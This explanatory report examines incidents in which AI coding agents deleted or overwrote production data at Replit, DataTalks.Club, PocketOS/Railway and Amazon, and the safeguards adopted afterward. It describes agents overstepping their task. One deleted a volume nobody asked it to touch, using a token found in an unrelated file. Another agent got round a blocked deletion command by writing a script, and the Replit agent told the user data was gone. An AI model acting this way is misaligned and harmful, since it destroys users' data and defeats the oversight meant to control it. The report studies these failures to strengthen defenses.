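In Replit's current arrangement, described in *Development and production databases*, an app finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which contains the database's address and password. The setting points to the development database in the editor and in the agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app. If the agent ran `npm run db:push` in an ordinary session today, the command would change the development database.

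The agent can still read live data for most apps through a read replica, an up-to-date copy of the production database that accepts no changes. For example, the agent can investigate a customer's missing order but cannot alter it.

Changes to the structure of the database, such as a new column, reach production in these steps:

1. The agent makes the change in the development database.
2. The user chooses to publish the app.
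3. A program called drizzle-kit compares the two databases and works out what has to change in production. It follows fixed rules, so no language model makes this decision.
4. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data, and lets the user try the app on a copy of production that already has the changes.
5. The user approves, and Replit applies the changes to the production database.

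The last step is human approval enforced by software. This also gives Lemkin part of what he wanted from his freeze, because his customers keep the old version until he publishes, however often the agent rewrites the app in the editor. The code in the editor remains unprotected, and SaaStr still describes the lack of an enforceable freeze as a problem on all vibe coding platforms.

### What separation does not stop

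Separation would have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's database, but it protects less against mistakes that reach production in other ways. The table applies Replit's documented rules to five such mistakes.

| Mistake | Does separation stop it? | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a table while building | Yes, the live data is in another database | Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the test data |
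| The agent deletes a column and the user publishes the change | No, if the user approves it | Restoring the production database |
| The agent writes code that deletes the wrong records once the app is live | No, because the published app can change live data | Restoring the production database |
| The agent changes an outside database that the user has connected | No, because Replit separates only the databases it manages | Whatever backups the outside provider keeps |
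| The agent copies a customer's details from live data into a public page, and the user publishes it | No, because the agent can read live data | Nothing, once somebody has seen them |

The second mistake is easy to make when renaming something. If the agent renames a column from "company" to "employer", Drizzle-kit detects the same change as if the agent had deleted "company" and created an unrelated column. Replit therefore asks the user whether this is a rename. If the user does not confirm that it is, the old column is deleted, along with every customer's entry in it.

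A professional developer would probably understand the question, but many of Replit's customers use the agent because they are not developers. Even experienced users can be unsure what they are approving. One of them, who posted *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, had 84 tables in development and 71 in production, and wanted to keep the two databases different. He had turned on a setting that he expected to leave production alone, but the approval dialog still appeared. He had asked Replit whether pressing "Submit" would change his live database, and had not heard back when he posted.

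The third mistake is in the app's code rather than in the agent's use of the database. If a user asks for a feature that removes inactive accounts every night, and the agent gets the definition of "inactive" wrong, the published app will use its own legitimate access to the production database to delete real customers' accounts, even though the agent never touches that database. Only testing or a careful reading of the code would catch this before publication.

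Separating databases also does not protect uploaded files or stored credentials. In July 2025, Replit planned to separate those as well, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

### Restoring live data

Separating the databases has made recovery a little harder. When there was one database, a checkpoint covered both the code and the live data. Replit's *Data recovery* now says that rolling back to a checkpoint never affects the production database. To return a live app to an earlier state, the user has to restore the production database to a chosen time, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint, and publish again.

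Replit keeps a continuous history of each production database for seven days by default. Users can shorten this to as little as six hours or turn it off, and those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. Daily backups are a separate feature that customers on paid plans have to switch on.

Restoring the database also removes valid data added after the restore point. If a shop publishes a harmful change at 10 a.m. and notices at 4 p.m., going back to 9:59 recovers the deleted records but erases six hours of new orders. Replit warns that a user cannot restore forward afterward. The shop could instead open the 9:59 version in read-only form, find the missing records and re-enter them by hand, but this is practical only for a small number of records. Either way, the shop does the work and bears any remaining loss.

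### Older apps

Replit first released database separation as a beta feature for new apps. heise online reported in 2025 that it was expected to reach all users and apps within weeks, without users having to do anything. The rollout took much longer. Replit (2025) did not make its new database system, which automatically creates a separate production database, the default for new apps until December 2025.

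According to Replit's *Create production database when publishing*, owners of apps still on the older system have to turn on a separate production database in the publishing settings. If they also choose to copy their development data, it overwrites anything already in production, so an owner who selects this option by mistake could replace real customer data with test accounts.

Apps that users had made by copying another app, which Replit calls remixing, were at greater risk. Under the old system, the copy could keep using the original's database, so an agent working on one app could damage the other. Replit's *Shared database migration* told owners to move off these databases before Replit shut them down on 8 June 2026, 323 days after Masad's announcement. Owners whose data was only in the shared database had to export it themselves with a typed command, delete the old connection, import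 the data and publish again. Those who missed the deadline risked downtime or "permanent data loss".

Some apps may still use one database for both development and production. Replit's documentation explains how to check by comparing the database addresses used for each. If both addresses contain the same endpoint ID, a code that begins with "ep-", the app may still share one database, as Lemkin's did. Replit's restriction on the agent does not cover databases hosted elsewhere, so owners may also want to check for connections they added themselves.

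### Lemkin's later view, and a possible repeat

Lemkin kept using Replit. Soon after the incident, he told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey", and that next time he would challenge the agent if it told him his data was gone. On X, he warned more bluntly that people cannot trust powerful agents "by design" and should be completely sure which data an agent can touch, because it will touch whatever it can.

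In SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team*, written 125 days after he started, Lemkin reported more than 750,000 uses across at least ten live apps. He now blamed the first failure on an overly complex app and an immature agent. In 2026 he appeared with Masad at his own conference and described an agent that had taken over much of SaaStr's marketing. His continued use is decent evidence that Replit became good enough for his business, but weaker evidence that separating the databases worked, since the agent may have attempted fewer deletions as the models improved.

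There is no confirmed public case of the agent deleting a production database that was separate from the development database. The closest report is an April 2026 thread on Replit's user forum. According to its title, the agent ran `ALTER ROLE`, a command that can change a database account's password, and the app was down for more than ten hours. *Locked out of Replit-provisioned Neon database, production app down* may describe the same incident, but in it the user says he changed the password himself by accident and lost the new one. His app handled more than 1,000 active medical and legal cases. The data was intact, so a backup would not have helped him. Neon told him that only Replit could reset the password, and he was still waiting for Replit to answer.

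## DataTalks.Club and PocketOS: narrower permissions and delayed deletion

Replit supplied both the agent and the database. Many people get the two from different companies, which makes it less obvious who should make the repair. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, repaired his own setup. In April, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, made the main repair.

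### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Grigorev ran the course platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and managed it with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it has built in a "state file", and its destroy command deletes whatever the file lists. Without that file, Terraform runs as if nothing exists yet.

Grigorev (2026) recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that he was moving a new project's website to AWS on the evening of 26 February. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the course platform's Terraform setup, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was using a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform began to build a second copy of infrastructure that already existed. He says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*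 that he had turned off the agent's permission checks, and that the agent was already carrying out the plan while he wondered why the plan was so long.

Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. When the agent wrote that Terraform's destroy command would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one by one, he let it continue.

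The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m., but the automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev wrote that the data from older courses would have been permanently lost without that copy.

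Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but the agent could delete the real platform only because it could also overwrite the state file and run the destroy command without approval.

### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev called the incident his own fault. Most of his measures fall into four groups.

| Kind of measure | What he did | What could still go wrong |
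|---|---|---|
| Commands taken away from the agent | Turned off automatic execution and file writes for Terraform work; agents no longer run Terraform commands | He could turn the permissions back on |
| Deletion protection | Switched it on in both Terraform and AWS; kept earlier versions of backup files | Someone with enough access could switch it off first |
| Backups | Stored copies outside the database and outside Terraform's control; restores one every night as a test | He would lose whatever students submitted after the last backup |
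| Human review | Reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself | He could misread a plan |

He also removed two causes of the mix-up. The state file is now in AWS storage, so a new laptop will not start with an empty list. The new project has its own Terraform setup, so destroying one project would leave the other intact.

Deletion protection alone would probably have saved the database in February, because Terraform rejects a plan that would delete a protected item and AWS blocks the deletion of a protected database. Grigorev concedes that someone can still remove both protections from the command line. They work better against a mistaken command than against an agent that responds to an error by trying another method. He told Rootly he had seen a post in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex was blocked from using a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same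 thing.

The ban on running Terraform goes further, but it apparently depends on Claude Code's settings and not on AWS permissions. Grigorev does not mention giving the agent an AWS login without permission to delete. He told Rootly that an agent should have no access to a production database, but that he accepts the risk in his own case. He would use separate AWS accounts for development and production if each service had its own team, but he thought that was too much overhead for one person. This is a reasonable choice for a free course platform with good backups, though it leaves him relying on his own discipline, and he admits he is probably still overconfident about Terraform.

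His new review is stricter than his oversight in February, when he was also watching the agent. Permission checks were off then, so the agent did not need his approval, and the deletion went ahead because he failed to object. Now nothing runs until he types the command. In February, the agent had described the destroy command as a tidy way to remove duplicates. He now reads the Terraform plan, which lists each item it will delete, so the production database should appear in it by name.

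The backups are the best-tested part of the repair. At about 3 a.m. each night, a small program builds a new database from the latest automatic backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program counts the rows in a table to check that the database works, then stops the database and keeps it until the next night's copy is ready. Few of the deployers described so far have tested a repair even once. However, counting the rows in one table would not show whether another was empty. Students could also still lose the 21 hours of work since the 2 a.m. backup if a deletion happened at 11 p.m., as in February.

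### How PocketOS lost its database

The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a mismatched credential.
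2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. Nobody had asked for this.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives Railway commands. Within nine seconds the production database was gone, and so, it seemed, were its backups.

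The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who the customers were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes, counting from when the two men connected. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

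Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. As in the Replit case, a model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its action. The confession is more useful for a rule the agent quoted, which forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a database volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, would not have covered this case. Crane says PocketOS had also added its own safety rules. All of these rules were instructions to the agent, and the token allowed the deletion regardless.

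### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway responded the following Tuesday with a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Until that week, volume deletions sent through the API took effect immediately. Railway now holds all such deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them.

The delay already existed in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. An earlier post by Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how it works:

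1. Railway checks that the person is an administrator and, if they have set up two-factor authentication, asks them to complete it.
2. It marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators.
3. If somebody cancels in time, Railway restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, Railway destroys the data permanently.

The code in that post also shows that the program deleted the volume at once if a request did not ask for a delay or lacked certain details about the user and the change. The agent's request probably met one of these conditions. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf confirms that dashboard deletions had long had a grace period, but deletions through the API, which programs use, had not. Railway had therefore recognised the danger of accidental deletion and built a good safeguard, but had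 left it out of the API.

Crane had demanded something stricter, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's API still carries out any request with a valid token, because customers' automated scripts rely on this. Delaying deletion lets those scripts finish as before, without waiting for a person to confirm. But an agent can still take a customer's app offline by deleting its database, and the app will probably stay down until someone restores the volume.

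Delayed deletion also works only if somebody notices in time. If nobody at a small company reads email between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, any deletion before 9 a.m. on Saturday would become permanent before they returned. The PocketOS deletion took place on a Friday afternoon, when Crane happened to be watching.

### Backups that disappear with the data

Crane criticized Railway most harshly for keeping a volume's backups in the volume itself, so that one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab says that the API request deleted the backups along with the volume and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" offsite. Railway now delays deletion of the customer's own backups as well.

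Another customer, tlonny, had already worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* that accidentally wiping a production volume would also delete its backups. Wiping empties a volume without deleting it, and the delay does not seem to apply to wipes. In May 2026, shortly after the change, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help on Railway's forum in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a volume by mistake. The reply was that Railway emails a restoration link for a deleted volume, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* guide still carried the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

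Railway advises customers to keep their own backups elsewhere. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, only those backups survive the deletion of a project or volume. Grigorev had reached the same conclusion about AWS two months before the PocketOS incident.

### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagreed about whether he could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it gave unlimited control, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed and that the one Crane used had the broadest access available. He conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

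The table shows the options, based on Railway's *Public API* guide and published instructions for AI agents. The last column is inferred from what each credential can reach.

| Credential | Where it works | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach | Yes, and this is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | One workspace, which may hold many projects | Yes, if PocketOS's database was in that workspace |
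| Project token | One environment in one project | Probably not with a token for staging; probably yes with one for production |
| OAuth token with "viewer" access | The workspaces or projects that the user selects | Probably not |

The first three credentials allow the same actions and differ only in where they work. Crane needed a token for managing domains, but Railway offered none limited to that. If he was managing the domains of his live service, even the narrowest project token for the job would have covered production and could probably have deleted the database. Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is therefore only partly true. A project token would have protected Crane's other projects and environments, but perhaps not the database he lost.

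Crane also overstated his case. According to a reply to mariocodesforfun on Railway's forum, tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them. A company could therefore invite a user with a limited role and use that person's token. That would be awkward for a small business, and another customer in the thread asked for a read-only token to make AI agents safer. OAuth, a system for granting an app access through a browser, offers three levels of access (viewer, member and administrator), but Railway intends it mainly for apps that act on a user's behalf.

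Abdelwahab promised that Railway would review how customers choose a token. Railway's guide now has a table to help them choose, and the company instructs agents to use "the narrowest token that does the job". Yet as of December 2026, a customer who wanted the broadest token had to select an option called "No workspace", which sounds more like a limit than access to everything. When Railway later introduced access groups, which control who in a company can see which projects, it warned customers that the groups do not change what a workspace token can reach.

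Railway did more about forgotten tokens after an unrelated security breach. On 21 October 2026 it disclosed that an intruder might have read customers' stored credentials, and it cancelled API and project tokens created before the incident, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026), a post for the competing database company Prisma. Any token still in an old file, like the one the agent found, should have stopped working, but customers can still leave new tokens in files.

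### Whether fixed tools can stop an agent

Railway also recommended a different way to connect agents, through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. The server limits an agent to a fixed list of actions instead of letting it send any request. The user logs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a token that expires within an hour. Abdelwahab wrote that because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

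Crane noted that Railway was already promoting the server the day before his database disappeared, so the company had not built it in response to PocketOS. De Arkland's launch post, *Better Rails for Agents*, lists seven tools. Five perform simple tasks, such as listing projects or restarting a service. The sixth, `accept-deploy`, applies whatever changes are waiting in a project, which can include removing a volume. The seventh, `railway-agent`, passes a request in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent, which works out the steps itself. These last two tools therefore allow many actions that the list does not name.

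In May 2026, a Railway customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's agent had replaced a volume it suspected was corrupted. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them. If the bot was right, holding changes for review had worked as intended.

The second report, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026), from July, describes real damage. The customer had asked the agent to install a new program next to a live app. By the customer's account, the agent created a database for the program but then connected the program to the production database, which was overwritten. The 48-hour delay did not apply because the agent had not deleted a volume. It had only entered the wrong address in a setting, and almost any useful list of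 tools has to include changing settings.

The list of tools on Railway's server has also grown. De Arkland hoped to cut it below seven, but by December 2026 it had 61, including ones that delete backups and reset database passwords. Railway marks some actions as destructive but relies on the customer's software to ask for confirmation. Anthropic promises in its listing for the Railway connector that destructive actions need explicit confirmation. That may be true in Claude's own app, but it wouldn't be in a program that ignores the marks, or for a user who has turned off permission checks, as Grigorev had. A second version of the server, which runs on the user's computer, shows a preview and then requires the value `confirm: true`. An agent can supply that value itself, so this safeguard doesn't meet Crane's demand.

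In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that connects agents using the customer's existing Railway login, and this is now the default. It is convenient, but only the OAuth connection includes the browser step in which the user picks individual projects. The login is also stored on the customer's computer, where an agent that can run commands could use Railway's ordinary command-line program and bypass the fixed tools. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it found a token and called the API directly. A fixed list of tools restricts an agent only if the agent has no other means of access. Railway advises customers to limit the connection to "non-critical environments where possible", which is more cautious than saying an agent cannot go rogue.

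### What "can't happen" covers

Abdelwahab wrote that after the change to the API, "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is true if "this issue" means the immediate, permanent deletion of a volume through the API. But an agent with a broad token can still do several things that would feel much the same to a customer.

| Action | What Railway's changes did | What could bring the data back |
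|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume | Made it reversible for 48 hours | Cancelling in time |
| Wiping a volume | Apparently nothing | A copy stored elsewhere |
| Deleting or overwriting records in the database | Nothing | A backup or a point-in-time restore, if the customer had set one up |
| Deleting a single backup | Added a tool that lets agents do it | Another copy |

Railway's point-in-time restore is a strong recovery measure for the third row. It records every change to a database and can recreate the database as it was at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. It creates a new database and leaves the old one in place, so a bad restore does no further damage. In July 2026, however, only Railway's more expensive Pro plan included this feature or ordinary backups for Postgres, the database system that many Railway customers use.

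After the deletion, Cooper also promoted a product called Guardrails, describing it as topical. At the time it had two policies, neither of which concerned deletion. They let administrators stop other members from creating public web addresses or opening public network connections.

### What Cursor and PocketOS changed

Cursor does not seem to have announced any change. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC News was still asking both for comment when Leib's article appeared. Leib credits Cursor with new guardrails, but they are the ones described in Railway's post. Crane complained that Cursor advertised protections against destructive commands, and that in December 2025 a member of its team had acknowledged a critical bug in the limits on its planning mode. Unless Cursor has made a change, its agent could presumably still search a customer's files for a token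 and use it on any service whose API deletes immediately.

PocketOS hasn't described any repair to its own setup either. Crane restored the old backup, contacted lawyers and urged other Railway customers to check their tokens and keep backups elsewhere. He told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day. He may well have followed his own advice, but he publicly called for changes by Railway and Cursor. Grigorev asked nothing of Anthropic or AWS, and his measures would still help if he switched to another agent. Railway's deletion delay, however, protects thousands of people who have never heard of PocketOS and would never have changed their own settings.

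The next customer to lose data could easily have to bear the loss. Cursor's terms cap its liability, and Railway refused to restore denseflux's data. Its support bot said Railway does not reverse user-initiated actions, "which includes actions taken by the Agent on your behalf". The bot told denseflux to turn on backups, insisted that the cheaper Hobby plan included them, and apologised when a screenshot showed that it did not. Railway may have had no usable copy of the overwritten database, but it had found one for Crane, whose post had more than 6.8 million views. Denseflux got three replies from a bot before Railway marked the thread as solved.

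## Amazon: a second engineer's approval for production access

In December 2025, an AI agent interrupted an Amazon service. Amazon had built the agent, ran the cloud it acted on and employed the engineer using it, so it alone was responsible for the repair, unlike after the PocketOS deletion, when three companies could argue over who should make it. Amazon blamed the engineer, but it also began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production.

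### Two accounts of the December interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025 and also sells it to other companies. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied on its corporate website that the cause was user error, not AI.

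| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and re-created an environment | Its public statement does not describe this |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | A misconfigured role gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second incident | A smaller outage involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

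Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed in mainland China, that an engineer was using Kiro, and that the engineer had more permissions than he should have. Amazon did not deny that AI was involved, but called its involvement "a coincidence". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts without endorsing either.

Accounts of the failure's size differ, but it was small in all of them. Amazon said the failure affected one of AWS's 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects that Cost Explorer failed for the whole Chinese partition, a separate section of AWS (Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*).

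Amazon's denial of a second incident covers only AWS. The company first told the Financial Times that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that something had happened. In a later post, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second failure affected only an internal system.

### Why both accounts can be true

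An agent can delete an environment only if it attempts the deletion and its permissions allow it. The Financial Times's sources emphasised the attempt, while Amazon emphasised the permissions. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Kiro's command would have failed with an access error if its role had been narrower. The broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had proposed a smaller repair.

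Amazon argued, correctly, that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work, but this does not show that the risk is equal. An engineer with excessive permissions may never delete a live environment, because he knows what depends on it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Qu found that coding agents overreach more often when their software lets them carry on without asking, which is a good reason to give an agent fewer permissions than its user has.

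Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting. Nobody has said publicly whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off the authorisation requests. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in both incidents engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that the requests were off.

### Blaming the user while changing the rules

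Amazon attributed the incident to user error, but AWS still introduced what it called numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access and staff training. The Decoder argues that adding these only after the incident does not fit well with the claim of simple user error. Amazon responds that it reviews every incident, whatever its impact, and that misconfigured access needs correcting whichever tool exposed it.

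Amazon is right to require a second engineer's approval for production access, because the requirement guards against mistakes by Kiro, any agent that replaces it, and tired engineers. Amazon's case for blaming the engineer is much weaker. If one person can interrupt a service without a colleague seeing the change, the company's controls are at fault. Engineers don't normally set their own permissions, and the Financial Times reported that the engineers in both incidents had not needed the second approval that AWS would normally require.

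Amazon's leaders had also set its engineers a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in a diagnosis that doesn't blame AI. Quinn could not recall AWS ever publicly demanding that the newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage.

In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for the software engineer's role. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) stresses the outcome of the work over the choice of tools. That gives engineers more freedom than a usage target would, but it probably also makes them responsible for what their agents do.

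Blaming the user matters most for the other businesses that pay for Kiro. Amazon has not announced any change to the agent in response to the incident, and AWS's internal peer review does not protect these customers. Amazon says they need to configure which actions Kiro can take. By the same reasoning, if Kiro deleted a customer's environment, the customer would be at fault for having allowed it.

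### What the second engineer can stop

Training works only if engineers remember it and have time to apply it, whereas software can enforce peer review. If AWS's systems block access until a second person approves, neither an engineer nor an agent using the engineer's permissions can access production alone. Amazon has not described the mechanism, but the word "mandatory" suggests that software enforces the rule.

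However, a reviewer who approves access may not see what happens next. Suppose an engineer asks for access to fix a fault in Cost Explorer, and a colleague approves the reasonable request. When the agent later proposes deleting the environment, the colleague is no longer involved. Quinn describes the new rule as review of AI-generated production changes, but Amazon's own wording mentions only access. Reviewing changes would be a much stronger safeguard, because the colleague would see the plan to delete the environment.

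*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes checking an agent's code from approving its actions, since a command the agent runs may never appear in a code change. A team that already reviews its code may therefore have less oversight of the agent than it assumes.

Quinn also objects that peer review needs people, and Amazon has been laying people off. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. The cuts make it more likely that the colleague who has to approve a request is busy with other work. The totals don't show that AWS lacks reviewers, though, because many of the people cut in October were middle managers.

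### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site then had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March that kept customers from checking out. The site reportedly lost about 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before a staff meeting to discuss it. It also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied that this rule existed (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). It added that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and AWS was not affected.

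Amazon does seem to have added more general approvals. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents that set temporary rules for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing these systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the rules depended on which system an engineer was changing, not on whether the engineer had used AI. That is sensible, since a bad change to the checkout does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the reset began in March, its 90 days ended in June, and Amazon does not appear to have said which of the rules it kept.

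In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have helped, because the engineer made the change himself. A second engineer might have stopped the change, but only if they knew the wiki was wrong. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, and conceded that its systems had allowed a "user error to have broader impact than it should have". This explanation is fairer than the one Amazon gave for Kiro, because it attributes part of the fault to Amazon's systems.

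### How carefully people approve

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how people respond to agents' requests. It is not a neutral source, because it promotes auto mode, an alternative in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone do not prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3 in 100 were harmful.

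Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more informative experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did nothing. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

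| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 | 13.0% |
| Auto mode only | 800 | 76.0% |
| The tester only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

A person clicking through requests would therefore have added almost nothing to the automated check. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command ran. An engineer whose own service could be damaged would probably read the requests more carefully.

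AWS's rule adds a second person. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.254). In practice, each may relax because the other is checking. But a colleague who gets one request a day may do much better than someone answering their fiftieth prompt. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, against 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but they clearly give plans more attention.

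Many people avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users let the agent's actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the request did not contain enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should not take it as a sign that engineers trust the agent.

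Amazon's top security engineer has reportedly voiced similar doubts. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, an article on a local news site, Hembree (2026) quotes the engineer as saying that "humans are not terribly consistent".

Automated approval also has gaps. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases of its agent overreaching, the check let about nine (17%) through. In most of those, it flagged the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is the kind of work AWS's rule covers.

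*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring whether reviewers are paying attention by recording how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and by planting bad proposals that software blocks before they can do harm. If approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than under the company's policy. Amazon has not published such a test of its peer review.

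### When approval is a boundary

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers at an unnamed organisation who had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their agents could also reach production databases, and two deleted tables there. The tables were temporary ones that the developers had made and meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost. But nothing in the setup distinguished temporary tables from ones that customers depended on.

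Turning every approval request back on would be a poor fix, because the developers would have correctly approved these two deletions along with hundreds of harmless commands, and grown used to approving. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater". They recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary permission to change data when a task needs it, and a further authorisation before any command that changes the database's structure.

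The table applies these arrangements to a repeat of the Kiro deletion.

| Arrangement | What the person approves | Would it stop the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's default requests | Each action, by the engineer using Kiro | Only if the engineer leaves them on and reads them |
| AWS's peer review | Access to production, by a colleague | Only if the colleague asks what the agent will do there |
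| Read-only access by default | Nothing, until a task needs more | Yes, until somebody grants more |
| Authorisation before a destructive command | The deletion itself | Yes, if the reviewer understands what would be lost |

An approval requirement, even one enforced by software, restricts an agent only if the agent can't approve its own actions or bypass the requirement with another credential, such as the stray token in the PocketOS case. For the review to be useful, the reviewer must also see the specific action and its consequences, get few enough requests to consider each one, and be able to refuse without being blamed for the delay. A colleague with no deadline to meet is better placed to review the request than the engineer who wants the task finished.

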